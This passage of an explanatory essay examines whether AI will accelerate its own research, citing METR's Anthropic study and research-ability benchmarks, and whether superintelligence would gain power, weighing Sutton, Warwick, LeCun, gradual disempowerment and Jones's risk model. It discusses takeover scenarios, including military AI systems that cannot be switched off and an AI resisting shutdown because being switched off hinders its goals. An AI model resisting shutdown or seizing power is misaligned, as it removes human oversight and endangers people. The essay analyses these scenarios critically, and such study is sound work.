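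Chalmers quotes a version of the 0.5 case published in 1996 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. In his version, computer speed doubles every two years of the designers' work. Once the designers are themselves computers, each doubling halves the calendar time they need for the next one. The steps then take two years, one year, six months and so on, and the whole series ends within four years.

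No real process could double infinitely often, as Chalmers acknowledges, because physics limits both speed and energy. Practical limits would matter sooner. If no doubling can take less than a month, for instance because training a new model takes that long, growth in the 0.5 case becomes exponential after the fourth doubling. Even then, twelve doublings a year would multiply ability by about 4,000.

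### What decides the multiple

More able machines do research faster, but researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each doubling of ability takes more research than the last. If a doubling makes research s times as fast, and the next doubling needs h times as much research, then the next doubling takes r = h/s times as long. Suppose that h is 1.5. If machines with twice the ability do all research twice as fast, r is 0.75, so each doubling takes less time than the one before and an explosion follows.

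But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments are similarly important. In a model of this kind, doubling the speed of the researchers without adding chips makes research only about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of two). With h still at 1.5, r rises to about 1.06, and growth gradually slows. The same machines, facing equally hard problems, would produce an explosion if research did not also depend on computing power.

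Companies are also buying more chips every year, which speeds up progress even if AI contributes nothing. Chip factories and power stations limit this growth because they take years to build. Machines that were better at choosing experiments would ease this limit, since they would learn more from the same chips.

Data could be another constraint. Language models first learned from text that people had already written, and the supply of good text grows slowly. In mathematics and programming, a model can make up its own problems and have a computer check the answers. In other fields, the answers may have to come from laboratory experiments. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI a lot but that it helps less with laboratory work. Most experiments in AI research run on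 computers, which makes the field a likely place for an intelligence explosion to start, though the machines it produced might still be held back in other sciences by slow laboratory work such as growing cells.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

In September 2026, OpenAI published figures on how much its researchers use AI. AI agents now do 3.1 days of work for each day a researcher works, according to Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000. These figures measure effort and spending rather than how much faster the research went, since an agent can spend a day on work that turns out to be useless. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects recursive self-improvement. In an essay published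 the same day as the figures, he worried that nobody is ready for "a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence".

Google DeepMind looked for a speed-up in its models' improvement and found no significant one. In *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the news site Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that its internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

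A month later the head of the company, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, as reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. This is a loose use of the term, because people are still in charge of the research. Such help could be important and still leave the overall pace unchanged, for example if it only offset the growing difficulty of the problems. The October figures are better evidence about the pace, because Kavukcuoglu gave no measurements with his interview remark.

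The most detailed evidence of acceleration comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of model ability, which combines many tests, METR's central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details.

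METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and saw no obvious bottleneck in the next year. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study is still stronger evidence than a company's account of itself, because METR took no payment and could say when Anthropic had removed something important. But it covers only one company, and only tasks with clear answers.

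If METR is right, AI must be making Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, estimates that the factor is about ten. A model's ability depends on computing power as well as algorithms, so doubling overall progress through algorithms alone would require them to improve two to three times as fast. Experiments need chips as well as researchers, so the researchers would have to work at the square of that rate, or four to nine times as fast. Cotra's estimate is slightly higher because months of rapid progress have made further discoveries harder. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve. The two figures are encouragingly close, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the squaring step assumes that labour and experiments matter equally.

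An intelligence explosion would require more than a single doubling of the pace of progress. If each rise of a few points on Anthropic's index represents a doubling of ability, a steady rise means that each doubling takes as long as the last, which is a multiple of 1. If the pace increases once and then holds steady, the multiple is 1 both before and after the change. A multiple below 1 would require the pace to keep increasing, and METR's comparison of two periods cannot show whether it will.

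### Whether AI can do the research itself

The studies so far concern people who use AI, but an intelligence explosion requires AI that can decide what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models do this on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data. The model designed each experiment, a separate AI system wrote and ran the code, and the model used the result to plan the next experiment. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the study compared the models with the best human attempt. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours.

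The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At 2.3, it could match in about 17 hours a result that took an expert the full 40 hours. Each attempt cost about $280, compared with more than $9,000 for a person. This kind of efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since. In the terms of the model above, the multiple was about 1 in both periods, with a sudden change between them. But the recent period has been long enough for only about three doublings.

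The models' final results have not improved any faster over time. Relative to the experts' scores, they doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Because progress on a problem slows down towards the end, a model that is slightly ahead can reach the expert's final score many hours earlier and still finish only slightly higher. So the recent gains have mostly saved computing time, which matters if computing power is the bottleneck, but they have done less to advance research.

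Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. None of the models' 540 final submissions contained a component new to the literature, and a search of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs found none either. Most of the models' good submissions combined known techniques, as did 72 percent of the human experts' submissions, none of which contained anything wholly new. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for an invention. The test also gave everyone a clear score to aim at, which real research seldom does. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tried became roughly half as efficient, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

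In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested directly whether AI models can invent a training technique. Human researchers had recently published a technique in which an AI system learns from its own mistakes, and the models, which had never seen it, had to find one that worked as well. The best attempts achieved at most 15 percent of the improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test is hard because it compares the models with a human idea known to work and leaves out the human ideas that failed. It also covers only one technique so far. Even so, a system that could run AI research alone should do much better.

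AI models are also weak at judging which projects are worth doing. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test that uses 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asks which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Human researchers picked the preferred proposal about 77 percent of the time and the model Fable 5 about 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test this skill, because they chose the problems themselves. If models improve at it more slowly than at designing experiments, people may keep choosing the questions while machines do most of the work of answering them.

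### When people expect it to happen

For years, the usual source for expert opinion was a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts. In the largest, in autumn 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier.

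When the question was about occupations instead of tasks, the researchers gave an even chance of full automation only by 2116, although an occupation is made up of tasks. The estimate changed by 69 years with the wording and by 13 years from one survey to the next, so it is weak evidence about the date. The surveys do show that most researchers took the possibility seriously before the models of the last three years appeared.

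The detailed forecasts with the shortest timelines now come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described AI research becoming fully automatic and leading to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress had gone at only about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of anyone in the group, gave a 50 percent chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The group uses this term to mean, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

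METR's report changed their minds. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
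| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each gain in ability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Use the group's own model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but the methods are not independent, since several rely on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic. If Anthropic is unusual, or the speed-up is nearer the low end of METR's range, several of the dates would move later. The group's own model had also done badly. In August, its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's report implied. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge this, and when they published they had not worked out why the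 model was wrong. Keeping only the runs that fit the new figure updates such a model but does not explain its mistake.

Other extrapolations also give early dates. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive projection gives superintelligence within a year. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an earlier version of the AI Futures Project's model, its middle estimate for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, because it assumes that results from small experiments on one chip also hold for research at the largest companies.

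A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is a serious possibility, but the evidence does not yet make it the most likely outcome. Progress at one leading company has probably sped up, probably in large part because of AI. But people still do better on tests of invention and of choosing projects, and nobody has yet measured whether the rate of acceleration is increasing. The forecast for 2027 also assumes that nobody deliberately slows the work down much. Lifland and colleagues hope that someone will, and call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

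## Whether power follows intelligence

A company that owned a superhuman AI researcher might keep control of it, as the owner of a chess program does, but many of those who expect machines to get ahead doubt that this would last. Richard Sutton gave one of the shortest arguments for that view in September 2025, in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*:

1. No government or organisation runs humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
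2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". Since this includes augmented humans, the beings in charge might be people who had merged with machines. Patel accepted all four premises but was less comfortable than Sutton with the conclusion.

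### Whether anyone could hold the technology back

Although the world has no government, states that agreed about little else have sometimes managed to stop a technology, which takes much less agreement than running the world.

Rival countries agreed to stop making the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, during the Cold War. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified it, and production of the most harmful chemicals has almost ended. Stopping was fairly cheap because manufacturers could sell substitutes. Scientists could also detect cheating. When emissions of one banned chemical rose after 2012, they measured the rise in the air and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the authorities there acted.

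No binding global treaty bans human reproductive cloning, but many countries do. According to an opinion piece in The Guardian, nobody has cloned a human being, although it has been technically possible for more than a decade. The piece adds that the only scientist to have genetically engineered humans went to prison. He had already produced the babies by then, so such norms make breaches rare but not impossible. People also had little to gain from cloning, since hardly anyone wants a cloned child and an army of clones would take twenty years to grow up.

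Biological weapons are a closer parallel to AI. A 1972 treaty bans them, and most states have apparently complied, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest bioweapons programme in history. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives this as the best example of a government secretly doing what most people condemn. Such work is easy to hide because a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory.

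| | Gain from going ahead | Substitute | Can outsiders detect a breach? | Harm from a single breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | modest | yes | yes, by testing the air | small |
| Human cloning | small | other fertility treatments | not reliably | small for the world |
| Biological weapons | uncertain | other weapons | with difficulty | possibly enormous |
| Superintelligence | enormous | less capable AI, for many uses | large data centres, yes; what they are training, with difficulty | possibly enormous |

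Superintelligence has most in common with biological weapons, but far more money is at stake.

The historical record of restraint is still better than most people assume. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the technology governance researcher Matthijs Maas, lists dozens of inventions that states or companies delayed or dropped. States began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. In the early 1990s, the American defence research agency DARPA cancelled a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think". People forget these cases because they never see technologies that weren't built. Some are weak evidence of restraint, since the sponsors had decided that the technology would not work or would cost too much. Maas also warns that AI mostly lacks the features that made restraint easier, such as control by a single institution or a long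 wait before a project could earn money. AI companies can sell products at almost every stage of development.

Large potential gains do not guarantee that anyone will pursue a technology. AI Impacts estimates that cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that, yet scientists and activists have prevented most research. However, no company could charge for most of those benefits, because they would go to the whole world, whereas AI developers can charge for the benefits of their systems. A ban on AI that worked as well as nuclear regulation might also still fail, because two nuclear power stations are only about twice as dangerous as one, while a single AI system might endanger everyone.

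A ban would also have to last. A ban with a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year has about a 36 percent chance (0.98^50) of surviving fifty years and a 13 percent chance of surviving a century. If the yearly risk is 0.2 percent, its chance of surviving a century is 82 percent. Nobody knows the real figure, and it would probably change over time. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent an invention much more easily than they can prevent its spread, so the risk of collapse would be lower if the ban came before anyone had built the machine. The lack of a world government is therefore a fair reason to expect superintelligence eventually, though it gives little reason to rule out a delay of decades.

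### Whether researchers will get that far

Sutton's claim that researchers will figure out how intelligence works is stronger than the argument needs. Companies train language models instead of writing them line by line. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) point out in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* that nobody knows how ChatGPT's ability to reason emerged from learning to predict the next word. A company might build a superintelligence in the same way, without understanding how it works. This would be more worrying than the future Sutton expects, in which people understand the minds they design and can therefore change them.

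El Louadi and Ben Romdhane also discuss why developers keep going despite calls to stop, citing profit, scientific progress and Gabor's law, the maxim that people end up doing whatever is technically possible. The abandoned weapons programmes are counterexamples to that law. Competition is a better explanation, since each company expects a less scrupulous rival to carry on if it stops, and governments think the same about other countries. But competition makes superintelligence inevitable only if the competitors cannot agree to stop, so this part of Sutton's argument is no more certain than his claim that nobody can stop them.

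### Gorillas and military computers

The claim that the most intelligent things gain power has one obvious precedent, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019). Campanella explains in *Which AI Risks Matter?* (2024) that the ancestors of gorillas gave rise by chance, around ten million years ago, to the line that led to humans. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but people have bigger brains, and gorillas now survive only where people leave them room. Humans may end up in the gorillas' position if they build machines more intelligent than themselves.

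People gained power over gorillas without setting out to rule them. They wanted farmland, timber and meat, and took them from the forests where gorillas lived. Russell's worry about machines likewise does not depend on malice. In a *New York Times* article, he wrote that if people give a machine the wrong objective "and it is more intelligent than us, we lose" (Russell, 2019).

A single precedent cannot establish a general law, and this one differs importantly from AI because people have at least some ability to design machines, choose their goals and test a few first, which gorillas never had with humans. Intelligence was also probably necessary for human dominance but not sufficient. Human brains have been about their present size for some 200,000 years, and for most of that time people were too few to threaten gorillas much. They became a threat through farming, better tools and large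 organisations, which drew on knowledge built up over many generations. Machines would not need as long, because they can start with almost everything that people have written down.

Kevin Warwick, then professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, argued in *Come in humans, your time is up* (Warwick, 1997), a newspaper article that accompanied his book *March of the Machines*, that people dominate other animals because of their intelligence. He also described how machines might take over from people. Networks of intelligent machines could take over banking, share dealing and trade, since firms save money by automating. Armed forces would connect similar networks to missiles and pilotless aircraft. If two enemies had such systems, each system might fire first to beat the other, and the more intelligent one would win. Neither side could switch its machines off without leaving itself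 exposed. Warwick thought the internet was already too big to switch off, and that people depended on it too much to try.

In Warwick's account, the machines do not need to want power at the start. People hand over one decision after another because refusing would make them poorer or less secure. Warwick then predicts slavery and human farms, but this does not follow. Dependence would explain why people could not turn the machines off, but not how the machines would use their power.

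### Why the cleverest people rarely rule

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and a prominent critic of such warnings, told the *Financial Times*, in a remark quoted by Futurism, that if the smartest people wanted to dominate others, Einstein and other scientists would have been rich and powerful, but they were neither. LeCun also does not expect machines to want power. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) argues that evolution gave people a survival instinct, which leads to the urge to dominate, and that AI has no such instinct because it did not evolve. He has compared future AI to a politician's staff, who are often cleverer than their boss and mostly do not want the job. The philosopher Blay Whitby had already objected to Warwick on both points. *The supposed inevitability of robot domination* (Whitby, 2000) added that taking over would be hard work and that nobody had explained why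 robots would bother.

Some of this disagreement comes from the definition of intelligence. Andrew (1999), reviewing a later edition of Warwick's book in *In the Mind of the Machine*, complained that Warwick mostly equates intelligence with the power to dominate. Under that meaning, the most intelligent beings dominate by definition. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) found the same fault in his own definition, the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

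Legg and Hutter's similar definition avoids this problem because their formula compares agents in the same environments. Stalin had an army and a secret police, but someone else in his position might have achieved more. Sutton follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals", which also excludes resources such as armies. But if intelligence excludes what an agent already controls, it does not guarantee power, because agents in the real world start from very different positions. Even the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, says in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power.

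Patel thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust that make other people cooperate. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate. Intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain had many people like him, and this helped it build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated companies to beat their competitors through ordinary commercial competition, and thinks this is more likely than a single AI outwitting everyone.

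LeCun's example does not refute this version of Sutton's premise, because Einstein was one man. A company of ten thousand Einsteins who never slept and charged less than their competitors might have become very rich. Machines could also have the skills Einstein lacked. A reader of Patel's essay suggested that an AI could combine a great physicist's understanding with a successful politician's feel for people, and run as thousands of cooperating copies.

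Andrew argued, however, that a breakaway group of machines would face humans working together with loyal machines, which makes a takeover look less likely. His argument depends on the loyal machines being about as capable as the others, and on people being able to tell which ones are loyal. LeCun's claim about motives is less reassuring, because a machine could resist people without having an urge to dominate. Being switched off would make almost any goal harder to achieve, and companies deliberately train AI agents to pursue goals.

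### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but remained tools, and object to thinking of it as a rival species. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they split intelligence into capability and power, and argue that treating the two as the same has confused people about what advanced AI would do. They expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI, and controlling it to make up more and more of human work.

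They argue that a new capability changes nothing until someone turns it into a product, people learn to use it, and organisations and laws adapt, which can take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology. Another example is ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day, and use rose sharply only when OpenAI made ChatGPT switch to them automatically. That change shows that a company can sometimes remove such a delay with one update.

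Many of the limits on an AI system's power are therefore outside the system. A model that improved its own code would still need a licence to prescribe drugs and permission to spend a company's money. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this is not particularly hard. They also make the testable prediction that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They argue that teams of good forecasters with simple tools already come close to the best that anyone could do with the available information. If they are right, a machine could be far ahead of people in science and have little advantage in politics.

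In *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi (2026) take a similar view. They mock writers who expect advanced AI to remove whatever is wrong with human institutions and leave only progress.

These replies work well against the view that a clever enough machine would automatically be in charge. They work less well against Warwick, because licences and spending limits are human decisions, and competition may push people to relax them. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. METR's findings at Anthropic make that exception more important than it was in 2025, though they do not show that AI has achieved it, since people still direct the research.

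### Losing power without a rebellion

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose power even if every machine did as it was told. In their view, economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also need people. In the United States, workers receive about 60 percent of national income, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. If machines did the work more cheaply, economies and governments would need people less, and voters, strikers and shoppers would have less influence too. This could happen without superintelligence, since the machines would only have to be cheaper than people at most jobs.

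A state that lives on taxes from labour shows how it could happen. Suppose that it taxes all income at 30 percent, and that its economy goes through the following stages (the figures are invented, apart from the initial 60 percent share for wages):

| | National income | Total wages | Tax revenue | Share of revenue from wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do most of the work | 100 | 60 | 30 | 60% |
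| Machines do most of the work | 300 | 60 | 90 | 20% |
| Machines do nearly all of it | 1,000 | 20 | 300 | 2% |

As long as people do most of the work, even a selfish government has reasons to look after them. It needs healthy and educated workers, and a general strike would cut off most of its revenue. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this kind of dependence helped make states more responsive to their citizens.

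Companies then replace workers with AI because their competitors are doing so. By the time machines do most of the work, total wages are the same as before, but the state is three times as rich and could pay everyone a generous benefit. Many people would be better off. But a strike now directly threatens only a fifth of the state's revenue, and spending on schools no longer brings in much tax. The biggest taxpayers are companies that run AI, so ministers listen carefully to what those companies want.

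The government automates its own work for similar reasons. AI drafts laws, decides benefit claims and advises judges, more quickly and with less corruption than officials did. Ministers still sign the laws, but they increasingly can't understand them without AI. The army and police automate as well, partly because rival countries are doing it. Governments have always needed soldiers willing to obey, and soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on a crowd. An automated force removes that check, and AI surveillance can let the police break up a protest before it starts.

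When machines do nearly all the work, a country may still hold elections. But a government that ignored the result, or cut the benefits most people lived on, would lose hardly any revenue and would not have to fear a strike or a mutiny. In the worst case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people also have to compete with machines for land and energy, and can no longer afford what they need to live.

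Their main precedent is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue, needs little tax from its citizens, and is often less accountable to them. Norway has large oil revenues but is a healthy democracy, probably because it was already one when it found the oil. This suggests that good institutions can survive when a state depends less on its citizens' taxes. But Norway still needs Norwegians to work, run the ministries and serve in the army, so it does not show what would happen if a state stopped needing people for anything.

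In this story, power goes at first to the owners of AI companies and the officials who command the automated police. Rule by these few humans would become succession only if they stopped making the real decisions. Kulveit and colleagues think this could follow, because machines would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to check, and a company that insisted on checking would lose business to one that did not.

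Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the story leaves out resistance. Jedlička objects that it includes plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that corrects them, although people have often fought over new technologies and changed how societies used them. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and stop the process. They answer that each defence is open to attack from elsewhere. For instance, voters might use the state to protect wages, but companies that profit from AI would spend money to influence both the state and the voters.

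Jedlička is probably right that people would resist. Many would lose their jobs while they still had votes and the police and army were still mostly people. Whether resistance succeeded would depend heavily on timing, since each stage leaves people with less to bargain with. Resistance would also need a goal, and Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

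### From "inevitable" to "should not be resisted"

In the abstract of *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton goes further than he did with Patel. He suggests seeing AI as a major and inevitable stage in the history of the universe, and says people should therefore embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

Even if succession is inevitable, people have reason to try to influence it, because it could turn out well or badly, as Sutton accepts. Death is inevitable too, but people still wear seat belts because they care when and how they die. Patel made this point with the example of a Russian in the 1900s who was tired of the tsar and wanted change, but would still have been wise to ask what kind of change was on offer before supporting a revolution.

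In any case, the four premises do not show that succession is inevitable. If the first has a 90 percent chance of being true, and each of the others has a 90 percent chance if the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is about 66 percent (0.9^4). Succession could also happen in another way, such as through gradual disempowerment, so this is not an estimate of its overall probability. But the argument would show that succession is inevitable only if every premise were nearly certain, and the claims that nobody can stop the research and that power follows intelligence are less certain than that.

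Sutton has other reasons for welcoming succession. He thinks that the present state of the world is "pretty bad", that most people have little influence over it, and that humans should not feel entitled to have things go their way because they were here first. He also compares machines to children. These reasons suggest that succession would be good, or at least no great loss, and they would apply equally if people could easily prevent it. Sutton also wants the change to be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with calling it inevitable, since a change is voluntary only if people can refuse it.

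Believing that something is inevitable can also help bring it about. Jedlička uses the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. A developer who is sure that rivals will build superintelligence whatever happens has a reason to hurry and little reason to negotiate. Rivals who see this then have less reason to wait.

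## The case for building superintelligence to serve people

Most of the people building advanced AI say that superintelligence should work for humans, who would live longer and richer lives and stay in charge. Unlike Sutton, they do not say they want succession, although Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has also written favourably about humans merging with machines. They add that rivals will build superintelligence if they do not, that people will need powerful AI to protect them from other powerful AI, and that never building it would be a great loss. Several of them also think it could kill everyone, so these reasons have to justify a very large risk.

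### The benefits the builders expect

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, contains one of the most detailed forecasts. He thought AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, which might prevent or cure nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, said in a 2025 television interview that AI might help end all disease within about a decade. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay from the same year, Altman imagines people solving high-energy physics one year and starting to settle space the next. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, wants to give everyone a personal superintelligence that helps them with their own goals. He contrasts this with companies that would automate all valuable work and leave people to live on handouts from the proceeds.

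DeepMind's program AlphaFold has already greatly benefited biology by predicting the shapes of about 200 million proteins. Finding the shape of a single protein used to take months or years of laboratory work. But AlphaFold is a narrow system that can't plan, persuade anyone or copy itself to another computer, so it is also the best example for critics who think people could develop cures without building superintelligence.

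A general system might make discoveries that a collection of narrow ones never would, because someone has to decide which proteins are worth studying and what to do with the answers. It is less clear how much faster it would deliver cures. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new drugs must pass long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. Trials would also delay drugs designed by a superintelligence, though probably by less if it made fewer mistakes.

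These benefits are also not the companies' main aim. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) hopes AI will bring new therapies and material abundance, but says OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research and has chosen not to prioritize this. The company considers recursive self-improvement and automated safety research more urgent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also called *An Alien Mind*, would prefer AI that was worse at improving itself and better at mathematics or, ideally, medicine. He thinks competition pushes companies the other way.

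### How much risk the benefits could justify

The Stanford economist Charles Jones worked out how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for such benefits. In the second model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises economic growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent, but there is a one-off chance, δ, that it kills everyone as soon as people start using it. Using it is worthwhile if

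(1 − δ) × (value of the future with AI) > (value of the future without AI).

The result depends heavily on how fast extra wealth loses its value, which Jones measures with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if it is 3, a quarter as much. When γ is 2, the value of a year of life is

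u(c) = 7 − 1/c,

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average and being dead counts as 0. A year at today's average is therefore worth 6. Jones chose this figure because economists value a year of an American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. At ten times today's consumption a year is worth 6.9, and no amount of money can bring it above 7.

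Jones counts each year about 2 percent less than the one before. Half of this reflects a 1 percent chance of dying each year, and the other half is a lower weight on the future. Adding up all future years gives:

- Without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325
- With AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7

The 350 is what the future would be worth if everyone had unlimited wealth from the start. The amount subtracted is the loss from having less than that, and faster economic growth makes it smaller. The two sides are equal when δ is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. So a 5 percent risk would be slightly too high, even though after thirty years people would consume about 20 times as much as today with AI and only 1.8 times as much without it.

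Now suppose that AI also halves the death rate, so that life expectancy in the model doubles from 100 years to 200. Future years then lose only 1.5 percent of their value each year, and the future with AI is worth

7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.10) = 466.7 − 8.7 = 458.

The highest acceptable risk rises to 1 − 325/458, or 29 percent. Jones repeated the calculation for other values of γ, and for an extreme case in which AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once:

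| γ | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, lifespan doubled | Infinite wealth, same lifespan | Infinite wealth, lifespan doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 1 or less, people should accept any risk short of certain death in exchange for infinite wealth. Jones finds this unappealing, and many economists use higher values. With a γ of 2 or 3, wealth by itself justifies only a small risk, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more wealth. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because people would be risking life to gain more of it.

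Many estimates of the risk fall between these cutoffs. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which more than half of 1,580 AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander's own estimates of the chance of extinction range from one in five to one in three. If γ is 2, a 10 percent risk is twice what faster growth could justify, but well below the limit if lifespans double.

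Pinker is sceptical of such numbers and calls them "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins, 2026, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*). He has a point, because nobody has measured the probability of an event that has never happened. But Jones's calculation gives a threshold, so it doesn't need a precise estimate. Someone who cannot tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk may still be confident that the risk is above 5 percent.

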